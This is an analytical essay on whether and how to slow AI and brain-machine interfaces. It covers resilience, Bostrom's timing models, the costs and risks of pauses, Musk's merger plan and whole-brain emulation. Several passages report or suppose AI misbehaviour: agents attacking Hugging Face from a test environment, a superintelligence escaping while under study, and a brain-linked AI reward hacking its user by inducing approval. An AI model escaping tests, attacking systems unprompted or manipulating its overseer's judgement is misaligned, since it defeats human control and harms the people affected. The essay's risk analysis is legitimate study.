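Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more faith in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider AI a transformative technology, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely on aligning each model or on keeping models from people who would misuse them. They favour many kinds of defence and consider resilience the most neglected.

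This approach is especially useful when outcomes are unpredictable, because many defences work against dangers that nobody has predicted. A hospital with paper records and spare generators can survive a cyberattack from a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent that has escaped from a test, even if its managers don't know the attacker's aim.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could do a lot of damage if AI turned out to be more like electricity or the internet. Better defences are useful in both cases, so people can support them without first agreeing about superintelligence.

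Resilience doesn't help with extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody recovers from either. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence that this danger is not close. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended research and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved very quickly. But a test of current agents can't show how long the gap will last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs as the models improve.

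Kapoor and colleagues' own account of institutions also gives a reason for slowing down. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, they will probably be slow to build defences against it, while someone who wants to misuse a new model can start on the day of its release. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. That objection would not apply to a delay that gave hospitals and power companies time to improve their defences, provided it ended when the work was done.

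## What delay costs

Some patients will die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured, and others who can't move or speak are waiting for an implant that would help them communicate. Anyone who wants to slow either technology has to weigh these losses against the danger.

### The people who would wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

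A year's delay would cause far fewer than 62 million deaths. Some people die in accidents or wars, and others die of diseases that doctors can already cure. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, decades after the discovery of drugs that cure most cases. Researchers could also keep using existing models for medicine during a pause in training larger ones. But clinical trials don't make the loss much smaller, because a drug discovered a year late will usually reach patients a year late. Even if a year's delay caused only one in twenty of those 62 million deaths, about three million people would die.

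The group waiting for implants is smaller and harder to count. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 15 million people live with a spinal cord injury, but many can use their hands and most can speak, so they have less to gain from a device that types or speaks for them. About 30,000 Americans have ALS, the disease that took Casey Harrell's speech. Most people with ALS die within five years of their first symptoms, so a two-year delay could easily last the rest of a patient's life.

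Slowing implant trials today would directly affect few people, since Neuralink has only a few dozen users. Most of the loss would come later, when thousands of patients had to wait longer for an approved device. Delaying a device for typing would prevent little harm. With strong AI, the possible losses from both delay and haste are enormous.

### Bostrom's timing model

People often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model asks whether the operation would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is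 the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom does not conclude that people should accept a 97% risk, and he goes on to more complicated models. But the limit depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%. Caution has a smaller effect, since Buchak's example of a cautious attitude to risk, which squares the probability of the better outcome, lowers the limit only from 97% to 83%.

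The next model adds the option of waiting. It assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year and that a constant 2.5% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
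| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research reduces the risk very slowly, people gain little by waiting, and if it does so very quickly, they don't need to wait long.

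Other assumptions can change the best delay a lot. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.1 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. If, in addition, people value each extra year less the more years they have, it rises again to 1.1 years. They would then go ahead with a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

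Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Until strong AI exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects their work to progress very fast for a few months, fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, where strong AI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after it arrives is 9.4 months. If people could also choose how quickly to develop strong AI, the best policy would be the one he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing it as fast as possible and then pausing for a little over a year.

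The danger might begin before people deploy the system, contrary to what this argument assumes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. A superintelligence might likewise escape while researchers were still studying it, so a pause that began after its creation could come too late.

Amodei would take the extra time before people build the most dangerous system, whereas Bostrom would take it afterward. Amodei argues that even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. Like Bostrom, he thinks extra time is more useful late in development than early. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for alignment risks was like learning human psychology from bacteria, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

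### A simple rule for waiting

A simplified rule, offered here as an illustration, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose people now alive care only about surviving until superintelligence arrives and then surviving its arrival. If a share m of them die each year, and p(t) is the chance of disaster if they launch it after t years, each person's chance of doing both is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor, because people die, and raises the second, because the technology gets safer. The product keeps rising as long as

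−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > m

Here p′(t) is the rate at which the risk changes. It is negative while the risk is falling, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side is the proportional gain in people's chance of surviving the launch, and they should wait as long as it is greater than the death rate.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and decays at a continuous rate k, so that p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−kt). The two sides are then equal when the risk has fallen to m / (m + k). With a death rate of 1% and k = 0.5, that happens at a risk of about 2%, after 4.6 years. With k = 0.04 it happens at 20%, where the risk already is, so the best delay is zero. (A continuous rate of 0.5 cuts the risk by 39% each year. If the risk halved each year, the best delay would be 3.8 years.)

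Bostrom's death rate is also too high for judging delays of a few years. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it means that 22% of people now alive will die within ten years. The actual rate is about 0.75% a year, because much of the world's population is young, and it will rise only slowly as these people age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the rule gives a best delay of about five months with a death rate of 2.5% and about eight years with a death rate of 1%. In cases like this, much of the apparent need for haste comes from assuming a constant rate of 2.5%.

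The best delay differs from person to person. With k = 0.5, someone with a 6% chance of dying each year, roughly the risk of an 80-year-old, would want to wait about 15 months, and a healthy 20-year-old about ten years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have an interest in an earlier launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. Many grandparents would accept a later date for their grandchildren's sake, but he notes that young people also love their parents and so might accept an earlier one, which means these preferences may roughly cancel out.

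### Counting people who do not exist yet

All these results count only people now alive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers what follows if future people count equally. It estimates that the stars in our local supercluster could support 10^23 human beings at a time. On that estimate, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even without counting minds that run on computers.

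Bostrom concluded that people who count future lives equally with present ones should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the losses from delay look like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only about a billionth of what the future could contain, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, which is why he wrote that it would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

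The simple rule gives the same result if m is the share of all future value lost per year of delay. If m is one billionth and the starting risk is 20%, the best delay rises from 4.6 years to about 37 when k = 0.5, and from zero to about 400 when k = 0.04.

Delays that long are reasonable only if humanity is otherwise safe. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the dangers that build up while people wait, such as nuclear war. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, the simple rule would give delays of about 9 and 53 years. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a much higher risk.

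Bostrom's two papers are consistent. In 2003 he noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out that case and leaves future generations for later work. Settling the question of timing therefore requires deciding how much people who may never exist should count, which a better calculation can't determine. Even a small weight on them can justify a delay of decades instead of months.

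### Wealth and longer life

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a small chance, δ, of ending humanity. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < 10%

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so people should go ahead. If δ is 2%, the cost is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, and they show how much can depend on a difference that nobody knows how to measure.

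As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. With δ at 1%, they should stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as it does in many economic models, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. Under that assumption, even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble, because well-being has an upper limit.

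Longer life is the important exception, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces mortality. The case for moving fast therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth. It also depends on who is choosing. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people in exchange for a much higher standard of living.

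Such results are sensitive to small errors as well as to assumptions. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. Houlden corrected the results in August 2025 because the code had not always found the best choice. After the correction, pausing came out as the best choice in some cases.

### What a lifespan leaves out

Critics of Bostrom's paper mostly accept the arithmetic and object to what he counts. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit notes that ordinary people want more than long, good lives for themselves. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they want to understand the world they live in. Kulveit says the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes, because a planner who adds up years of life decides when to operate. Another commenter thinks the ethical assumption settles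 the answer in advance, because if only existing people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, people should obviously gamble almost everything on AI.

Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

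That distinction seems right. A couple may spend nothing on descendants five hundred years from now and still be horrified to learn that humanity will end with their children. If many people feel this way, a model that considers only their own lifespans overstates the risk they would accept. But they still might not be willing to wait for decades, since the same couple may desperately want a cure for a sick child.

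The model also treats immediate death as the worst outcome. One commenter fears that powerful people might align a superintelligence with their own wishes and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the extreme case where every failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good, the highest tolerable chance of failure in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%. Another commenter doubts that servitude would make economic sense once machines could do all the work better, though a ruler might want servants for other reasons. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment.

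People might also live longer without superintelligence. A commenter objected that the paper gives no probability for advances in biotechnology over the next few decades, though these could save many of the same lives. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but he thinks progress has been slow. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause later rather than sooner. The same possibility is a reason to keep using existing models for medicine during any pause.

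The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and the model would favour more haste for someone his age than for most people. But he fears AI will kill him before he turns 65. If he is right about the danger, someone his age can want a slowdown for entirely selfish reasons.

### How a pause can backfire

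A badly designed pause could make superintelligence more dangerous, although the calculations so far assume that waiting makes it safer. The most familiar worry is that careful developers would stop while others carried on. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of disaster today and a 5% risk after a pause, while a careless rival would run a 20% risk. The pause reduces the overall risk only if the chance that the rival builds superintelligence first is below one in three. Amodei warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian governments, which is why the later steps of his plan involve other companies and countries.

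Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months, so a company acting alone could not gain the two years Amodei has in mind.

A pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI capability, because chips and algorithms may keep improving while nobody trains larger models. If together they tripled effective computing power per dollar every year, the first training run after a two-year pause could have nine times the computing power of the last one before it. Researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between, and everyone else no chance to get used to them. Bostrom warns that after a much longer pause, dangerous AI might run on ordinary home computers, where nobody could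 control it.

wolajacy expects almost the reverse, an AI winter, and argues that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for the amount of money invested. The two worries partly exclude each other. A big jump requires somebody to keep paying for chips and research during the pause, and in an AI winter most investors have stopped. If companies did keep paying, governments could soften the jump by lifting the pause in stages. Common limits on measured capability, like those in Pachocki's pacing proposal, would also help, because a company with nine times the computing power would still have to stop at the next limit.

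Enforcing a pause can also do harm. In *DealBook AGI panel*, Constantin (2026) reports an exchange between Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who called for a pause, and Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, who said that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection is stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against a short halt at a few companies with enormous data centres. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Pausing too early could also exhaust public patience, so that people refuse to stop later, when stopping would do more good.

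Bostrom also describes how a temporary pause might become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water can keep putting it off for another minute. People who control the launch of a superintelligence might do the same, especially if they are healthy and waiting poses little risk to them. By the time they are old, younger and healthier people may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, except where a single powerful developer or an international body controlled the timing. Such control would also be the best protection against careless rivals during a pause, even though it would make the pause easier to extend forever.

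## Whether to slow both technologies or one before the other

If strong AI were slowed while work on brain-machine interfaces continued, the first superintelligence might appear among people with far more capable minds than anyone has today. Elon Musk wants to speed up work on interfaces for roughly this reason. Vinge was less sure that enhanced people would be safer than machines.

### Changing the order of arrival

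Bostrom named the policy of differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast and in what order technologies develop. He therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing all technology.

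Suppose a new weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, leaving people defenceless for five years. Delaying the weapon by two years and speeding up the defence by three would make both arrive in year twelve, closing the gap without banning either. The idea is old. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to make wars of aggression impractical by teaching cities to defend themselves. A safer technology can also replace a dangerous one, and *Differential technology development*, a paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, gives low-emission technologies as an example.

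A policy of slowing one technology before the other doesn't automatically favour slowing AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed early because it could help people deal with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and he thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. But his argument omits the possibility that more time to prepare could reduce those dangers, which is the main reason for slowing AI now.

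He also saw a strong case for pursuing intelligence amplification "as vigorously as possible", since smarter people could cope better with many kinds of danger. That case covers brain-machine interfaces only if they arrive in time to make AI less dangerous, and do so without speeding up AI or creating equally serious dangers of their own.

### Musk's case for merging

In 2015 Musk said of superintelligent AI, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it." By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect. *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a Wait But Why blog post from that year based partly on interviews with him, gives the fullest account of what he proposed instead.

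Musk argues that a person typing with two thumbs is so slow that a superintelligent AI would have little reason to wait for them. It would act by itself, and he thinks that the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. With a fast enough link, he argues, the AI would become part of its user. He compares this to how the cortex, which does most of our reasoning, relates to the limbic system, which is involved in hunger and fear. People say "I'm hungry" without blaming their limbic system, and someone whose AI solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it themselves. *Developing Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (Cussins, 2017) quotes his hope that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

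Musk also argues against concentrating power. If everyone came from Krypton, he says, Superman would be no threat, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be. He therefore wants billions of people, each joined to an AI, to make decisions about the future together. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compares the alternative to what happened to other primates once humans became much smarter, noting that some now live in zoos.

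The argument about power doesn't require implants, because giving billions of people a powerful AI on their phones would spread power about as widely. It would also spread the ability to do harm. If one person in a million would use such power to kill as many people as possible, a billion users would include a thousand such people. Musk expects the other users to restrain them, but that works only if defence is at least as easy as attack.

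Musk said in 2017 that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of brain-machine interfaces. That could be a reason to slow AI, but he now relies almost entirely on speeding up the interfaces. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that he planned to increase production of Neuralink's implants in 2026 to help humans keep pace with AI. In a July interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he saw no way to stop AI's progress, and that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if they had one.

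### What a person would add

Erler and Müller (2025) complain in *AI as IA* that the details of this merger are unclear. The biggest gap is what the human would contribute once the AI could think much faster and better.

Chess gives some idea of the problem. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter tournaments to see whether they could play better together than either could alone. For a while they could, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But chess programs kept improving, and a person who overrules one today will usually make its play worse. The teams stopped being useful because the human had little left to add, and a faster connection between player and program would not have changed that.

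Musk predicted that within a year or two someone with a Neuralink implant would beat a professional video-game player because of faster reactions (Fortune, 2024). This is plausible for a game that depends on reactions, but a shorter delay between deciding and acting wouldn't help anyone supervise a system that makes better plans than they do.

Tim Urban, who wrote the Wait But Why post, raised this objection with Musk, noting that a computer would still think vastly faster than its user. Musk accepted that an interface would not solve every problem, but said that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help and was "directionally correct". If people can express only about ten bits a second, though, they can answer at most about ten evenly balanced yes-or-no questions a second. An AI that made a million choices a second would have to make nearly all of them alone. Even if the interface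 let its user answer a hundred times as many questions, the AI would still make 99.9% of the choices alone.

Musk's best reply is his comparison with the limbic system, which is much less clever than the cortex but still gets it to spend a good part of the day finding food and avoiding danger. So a slower and simpler part of a mind can set goals for a faster one without checking each decision. But the cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in a body that both need to keep alive. An AI has no such history, so its developers would have to make it care about what the user wants, which is the alignment problem again. Until they solve that problem, the AI may ignore its user however fast the link is, and once they do, a keyboard will be enough for the AI to serve its user.

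A fast link might still help developers solve it. A person's brain activity could show that a plan made them uneasy before they could explain why, and an AI could learn from that. This is a reason to study using brain signals to train AI, but it is a much smaller hope than merging with AI.

### A link that runs both ways

The implants now in trials mostly read from the brain. An attacker could steal recordings or make the device say the wrong words, which would seriously harm someone who relies on it to speak. Musk's merger also needs a device that writes to the brain. Wait But Why imagines a hacker using such a device to secretly change how a person votes. It expects a large "brain security" industry to deal with the problem, but security companies depend on someone noticing an attack, and a victim whose opinions had changed might not realize that anything was wrong.

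The Morningside Group of 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers warned in 2017 that people were heading towards technology that could directly manipulate the brain mechanisms behind intentions, emotions and decisions. One headline described this as a warning that AI will hijack people's brains, which Cussins points out is not quite the same. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 show that an AI system can break into computers without a human attacker telling it to.

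The AI at the other end of the link might be a bigger problem than an outside hacker. If developers train it to do whatever its user approves of, and it can also write to the user's brain, the easiest way to get approval may be to produce the feeling of approval directly. This would be reward hacking with a person as the grader. Musk wants the link so that people can keep control of AI, but it would give a badly aligned AI access to the judgements people are supposed to control it with.

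The futurist Zoltan Istvan used to write enthusiastically about connecting minds to the internet. In a 2024 opinion piece for Newsweek, he expected most people without an urgent medical need to refuse implants, for fear that an AI would read or control their thoughts. He suggested working instead on ways to protect brains, such as shielding that blocks outside signals. This is also differential technological development, but within neurotechnology. It seems sensible to develop the defences before the devices that need them.

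### Eight years to the first patient

Interfaces also have to arrive in time. Neuralink had its first patient about eight years after it was founded. In 2017 Musk thought people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in eight to ten years, depending heavily on regulators. Nearly ten years later, the only users are a few dozen trial participants with serious medical conditions.

Musk's forecast for bandwidth looks even less likely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, he said that implants might reach a megabit a second in five years. Neuralink's best published rate is a little over ten bits a second, so the company would have to double it about every two months from now on to reach a megabit by August 2029.

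AI is advancing much faster than brain-machine interfaces. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish without help doubled between March and October 2026. Developers can test a new model within hours and put it on millions of computers within days, while a new implant needs surgery, months of observation and permission for the next trial. Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and thinks humans are unlikely to be in control in ten.

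A method without surgery could narrow the gap. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes Subsense, a company developing an interface based on nanoparticles that users would inhale through the nose. This would remove one obstacle, but the company would still need to collect many years of data to show that particles in the brain are safe over the long term.

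Musk's plan to merge people with AI through brain-machine interfaces has a problem whether or not AI can be slowed. If nobody can slow AI, the interfaces will probably come too late to help, by his own dates. If people can slow it long enough to build good interfaces, merging is no longer the only option, and they have to ask whether those years would be better spent on alignment.

### Replacing brain tissue or adding to it

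Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, asks which kind of enhancement could keep up with AI if engineering were no obstacle. Brain organoids are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Both organoids and electronics could replace part of a brain or add to it. Kitamura sets replacement aside because the skull limits the size of a replacement, while added tissue or hardware could keep growing.

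In Kitamura's model, a natural brain has a processing capacity of Φ, and enhancement adds to it. The added capacity has no upper limit, but an interface runs into a limit on *consent*. A decision counts as the user's own only if the user's brain does the processing that settles it. The machine can help, but the brain has to handle whatever passes between them, and this flow, F, can't exceed the brain's own capacity. If g gives the user's capacity for genuine consent and rises with both brain capacity and flow, then

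g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the machine, so there is a limit to what the user can truly agree to, however good the machine gets.

Kitamura counts organoids as part of the user's brain, so they avoid this limit. But the larger they are, the more they may change who the user is. Kitamura prefers a hybrid of organoid and interface because it needs less added tissue for the same total capacity. As AI improves exponentially, people would at first need no enhancement to keep up, then an interface, and finally organoids or hybrids.

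The model contains no data, and its results follow almost directly from its assumptions. For example, interfaces carry no risk to identity in the model because only organoids count towards that risk. Some patients said they no longer felt like themselves after deep brain stimulation, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. The hybrid's advantage also doesn't last. If AI capacity doubled every year, then ten years after it matched a human brain, a person would need added capacity equal to 1,023 brains to match it. A hybrid that put half of this into electronics would still need tissue worth about 511 brains, and it is hard to believe the original person would still be in charge.

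The argument about consent is more convincing. It doesn't depend on the exact bandwidth of any device, and it explains why a human with a very powerful machine attached might approve things without understanding them. Kitamura admits that the model leaves out how quickly enhancement technology could develop, an omission that may be the model's biggest practical problem.

### Making people more able first

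Istvan thought the most sensible course was to limit AI until people could merge with it more safely, but he expected rivalry with China and Russia to prevent this.

Enhanced researchers might make AI safer by solving the alignment problem, but they might also build dangerous AI sooner, and AI companies would presumably pay them very well. Safety might gain more from enhancement, because developers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error, while some safety problems may have to be solved correctly the first time, which takes foresight. But this is a guess about what smarter people would be good at and which jobs they would take.

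Genetics would be the slowest route. Musk told Wait But Why that he chose implants because "Genetics is just too slow", since a child takes twenty years to grow up. Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until implants can augment their intelligence. Such children would also need about twenty years from when the technology was ready to become researchers.

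If 1% of people now alive died each year, about 18% would die during a twenty-year wait. Someone who cared only about the survival of people now alive should then accept the wait only if the risk from building AI today were above about 18%, even if waiting removed that risk completely. For someone who counts future generations equally, twenty years is a short time, and the wait could easily be worthwhile.

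People can also amplify their intelligence with tools that already exist. Vinge thought that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Erler and Müller would call the workstation a tool rather than a true enhancement, since a calculator, for example, does sums for its users without making them better at arithmetic. The distinction may not matter much for alignment research, where the aim is to get the work done. During a slowdown, researchers could use existing AI models to study those same models. But they would be relying on systems they don't fully trust, and enhanced humans would have an advantage in that respect.

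### Emulation before AI

A more radical way to make people more able is *whole-brain emulation*, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. The software could run faster than the original and in many copies. In 2002, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but he allowed a possible exception for emulation. If it is important that the first superintelligence be an emulated human and not an AI, nanotechnology might need to come first, since it would make emulation much easier.

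He discussed the question at greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists three possible advantages of emulations over AI, each with a difficulty:

- People have a better idea of how a human mind performs. But they know much less about how a *modified* emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand.
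- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy good enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to keep its values, and humans are often not very nice.
- The transition might be slower, which would give people more time to keep control. But it is not clear why it would be slower, and a slow transition makes it more likely that many competing powers emerge, which Bostrom thought was probably bad.

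One participant in the discussion suggested basing emulations on elephants, which are intelligent and don't hunt. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

The most serious objection is that research on emulation might first produce *neuromorphic* AI, which resembles a brain in some ways but isn't a copy of any person. Scientists who learned how parts of the brain work could use the same principles to build an AI with much of a brain's power but without a human's values. Faster computers would also help both projects, and according to the summary, they could let developers build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works.

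Emulation would also leave the original problem unsolved, because somebody would probably still build AI later. People would then have to survive a second transition as well as the first. Bostrom thought the second might be easier, because emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and because the leading project might be far enough ahead that it wouldn't need to rush.

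Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of disaster. If emulation carries a 5% risk and lowers the risk from later AI to 12%, the total is

1 − 0.95 × 0.88 = 16.4%

This is a modest improvement. But attempts at emulation could instead lead to neuromorphic AI. If neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk, emulation is the better plan only when the chance of producing it is below about 26%.

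Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its overall effect was unclear once he included a second transition. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who were pessimistic about humans solving the control problem and who expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Emulation now looks much further off than AI. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has roughly a hundred billion. Getting emulation first would probably require holding AI back for decades, and brain research during that time might make the delay harder to maintain.

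### Vinge's elite

All these proposals assume that enhanced humans would be safer than machines because they would still have human values. Vinge hoped so too. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, since evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and remembering where they came from would make them kinder to people who remained unenhanced.

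He traced his fear of a "rather sinister elite" to the same inheritance. He thought much of our deadly rivalry was no longer needed, because losers today can often copy the winners and join them. Amplified people would still carry that rivalry, though a mind built from nothing might not. He was also unsure how long any human feeling would last. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he asked "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

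If Vinge is right about rivalry, people might do better to slow amplification and let AI come first. But he said only that a new mind *might possibly* be more benign. A mind without our rivalry could also lack our compassion, since nothing guarantees that designers would leave out only the rivalry. Today's AI systems also learn from human writing, including the rivalry in it, so they are not built from scratch.

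Enhanced humans have another advantage that doesn't depend on their being good. They differ from one another, so others might oppose one who became a tyrant. Copies of a single AI would probably share the same flaws and could all fail at once. This protection would be much weaker if only a few people had the technology, or if everyone who had it worked for the same army. The Morningside Group feared an arms race in augmented soldiers and wanted strict rules on military use. Erler and Müller add that soldiers may not be free to refuse a device, since armies expect them to obey orders.

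These dangers come from who gets enhancement and what it does to them. Regulators have a good opportunity to consider both, because a company approved to treat paralysis with an implant still needs permission to market it to healthy people as a way to become smarter. When a company asks for that permission, regulators can find out whether the device writes to the brain, whether it affects motivation, and who could afford it. They can leave the decision about enhancement until then without slowing today's medical trials. AI has no similar boundary, because the same training run can give a model the ability both to help design drugs and to break into computers. Anyone who wants to slow AI has to act earlier, before they know which of its abilities will matter most.

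## Whether development can be slowed, and how

Vinge doubted that anyone could hold back superhuman minds, even by acting early. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the outcome, because each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He also argued that any safety rule strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than its unrestrained rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

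Vinge's claim depends on what a country can expect if it races alone. Suppose that two countries can each race or hold back. Each gets a future worth 10 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. If racing alone is worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, and Vinge is right. If it is worth only 6, because a hastily built machine may turn on its makers, holding back is better whenever the chance that the other country will also hold back is above one in three.

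A government in deadly fear of superhuman machines would presumably expect one that escapes control to endanger the country that built it as well. Vinge's claim is therefore more convincing for governments that doubt the danger than for those that believe in it. But even frightened governments would need a way to check on each other, because otherwise none could be confident that the others were holding back.

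### Joy and Kurzweil

Bill Joy thought people could relinquish dangerous technologies because they had done it before. His main example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972. He expected that verifying a similar ban on parts of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be difficult but possible. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary.

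His example is poor, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory from the outside. Vinge's argument implies this result for a technology that is useful in war and easy to hide.

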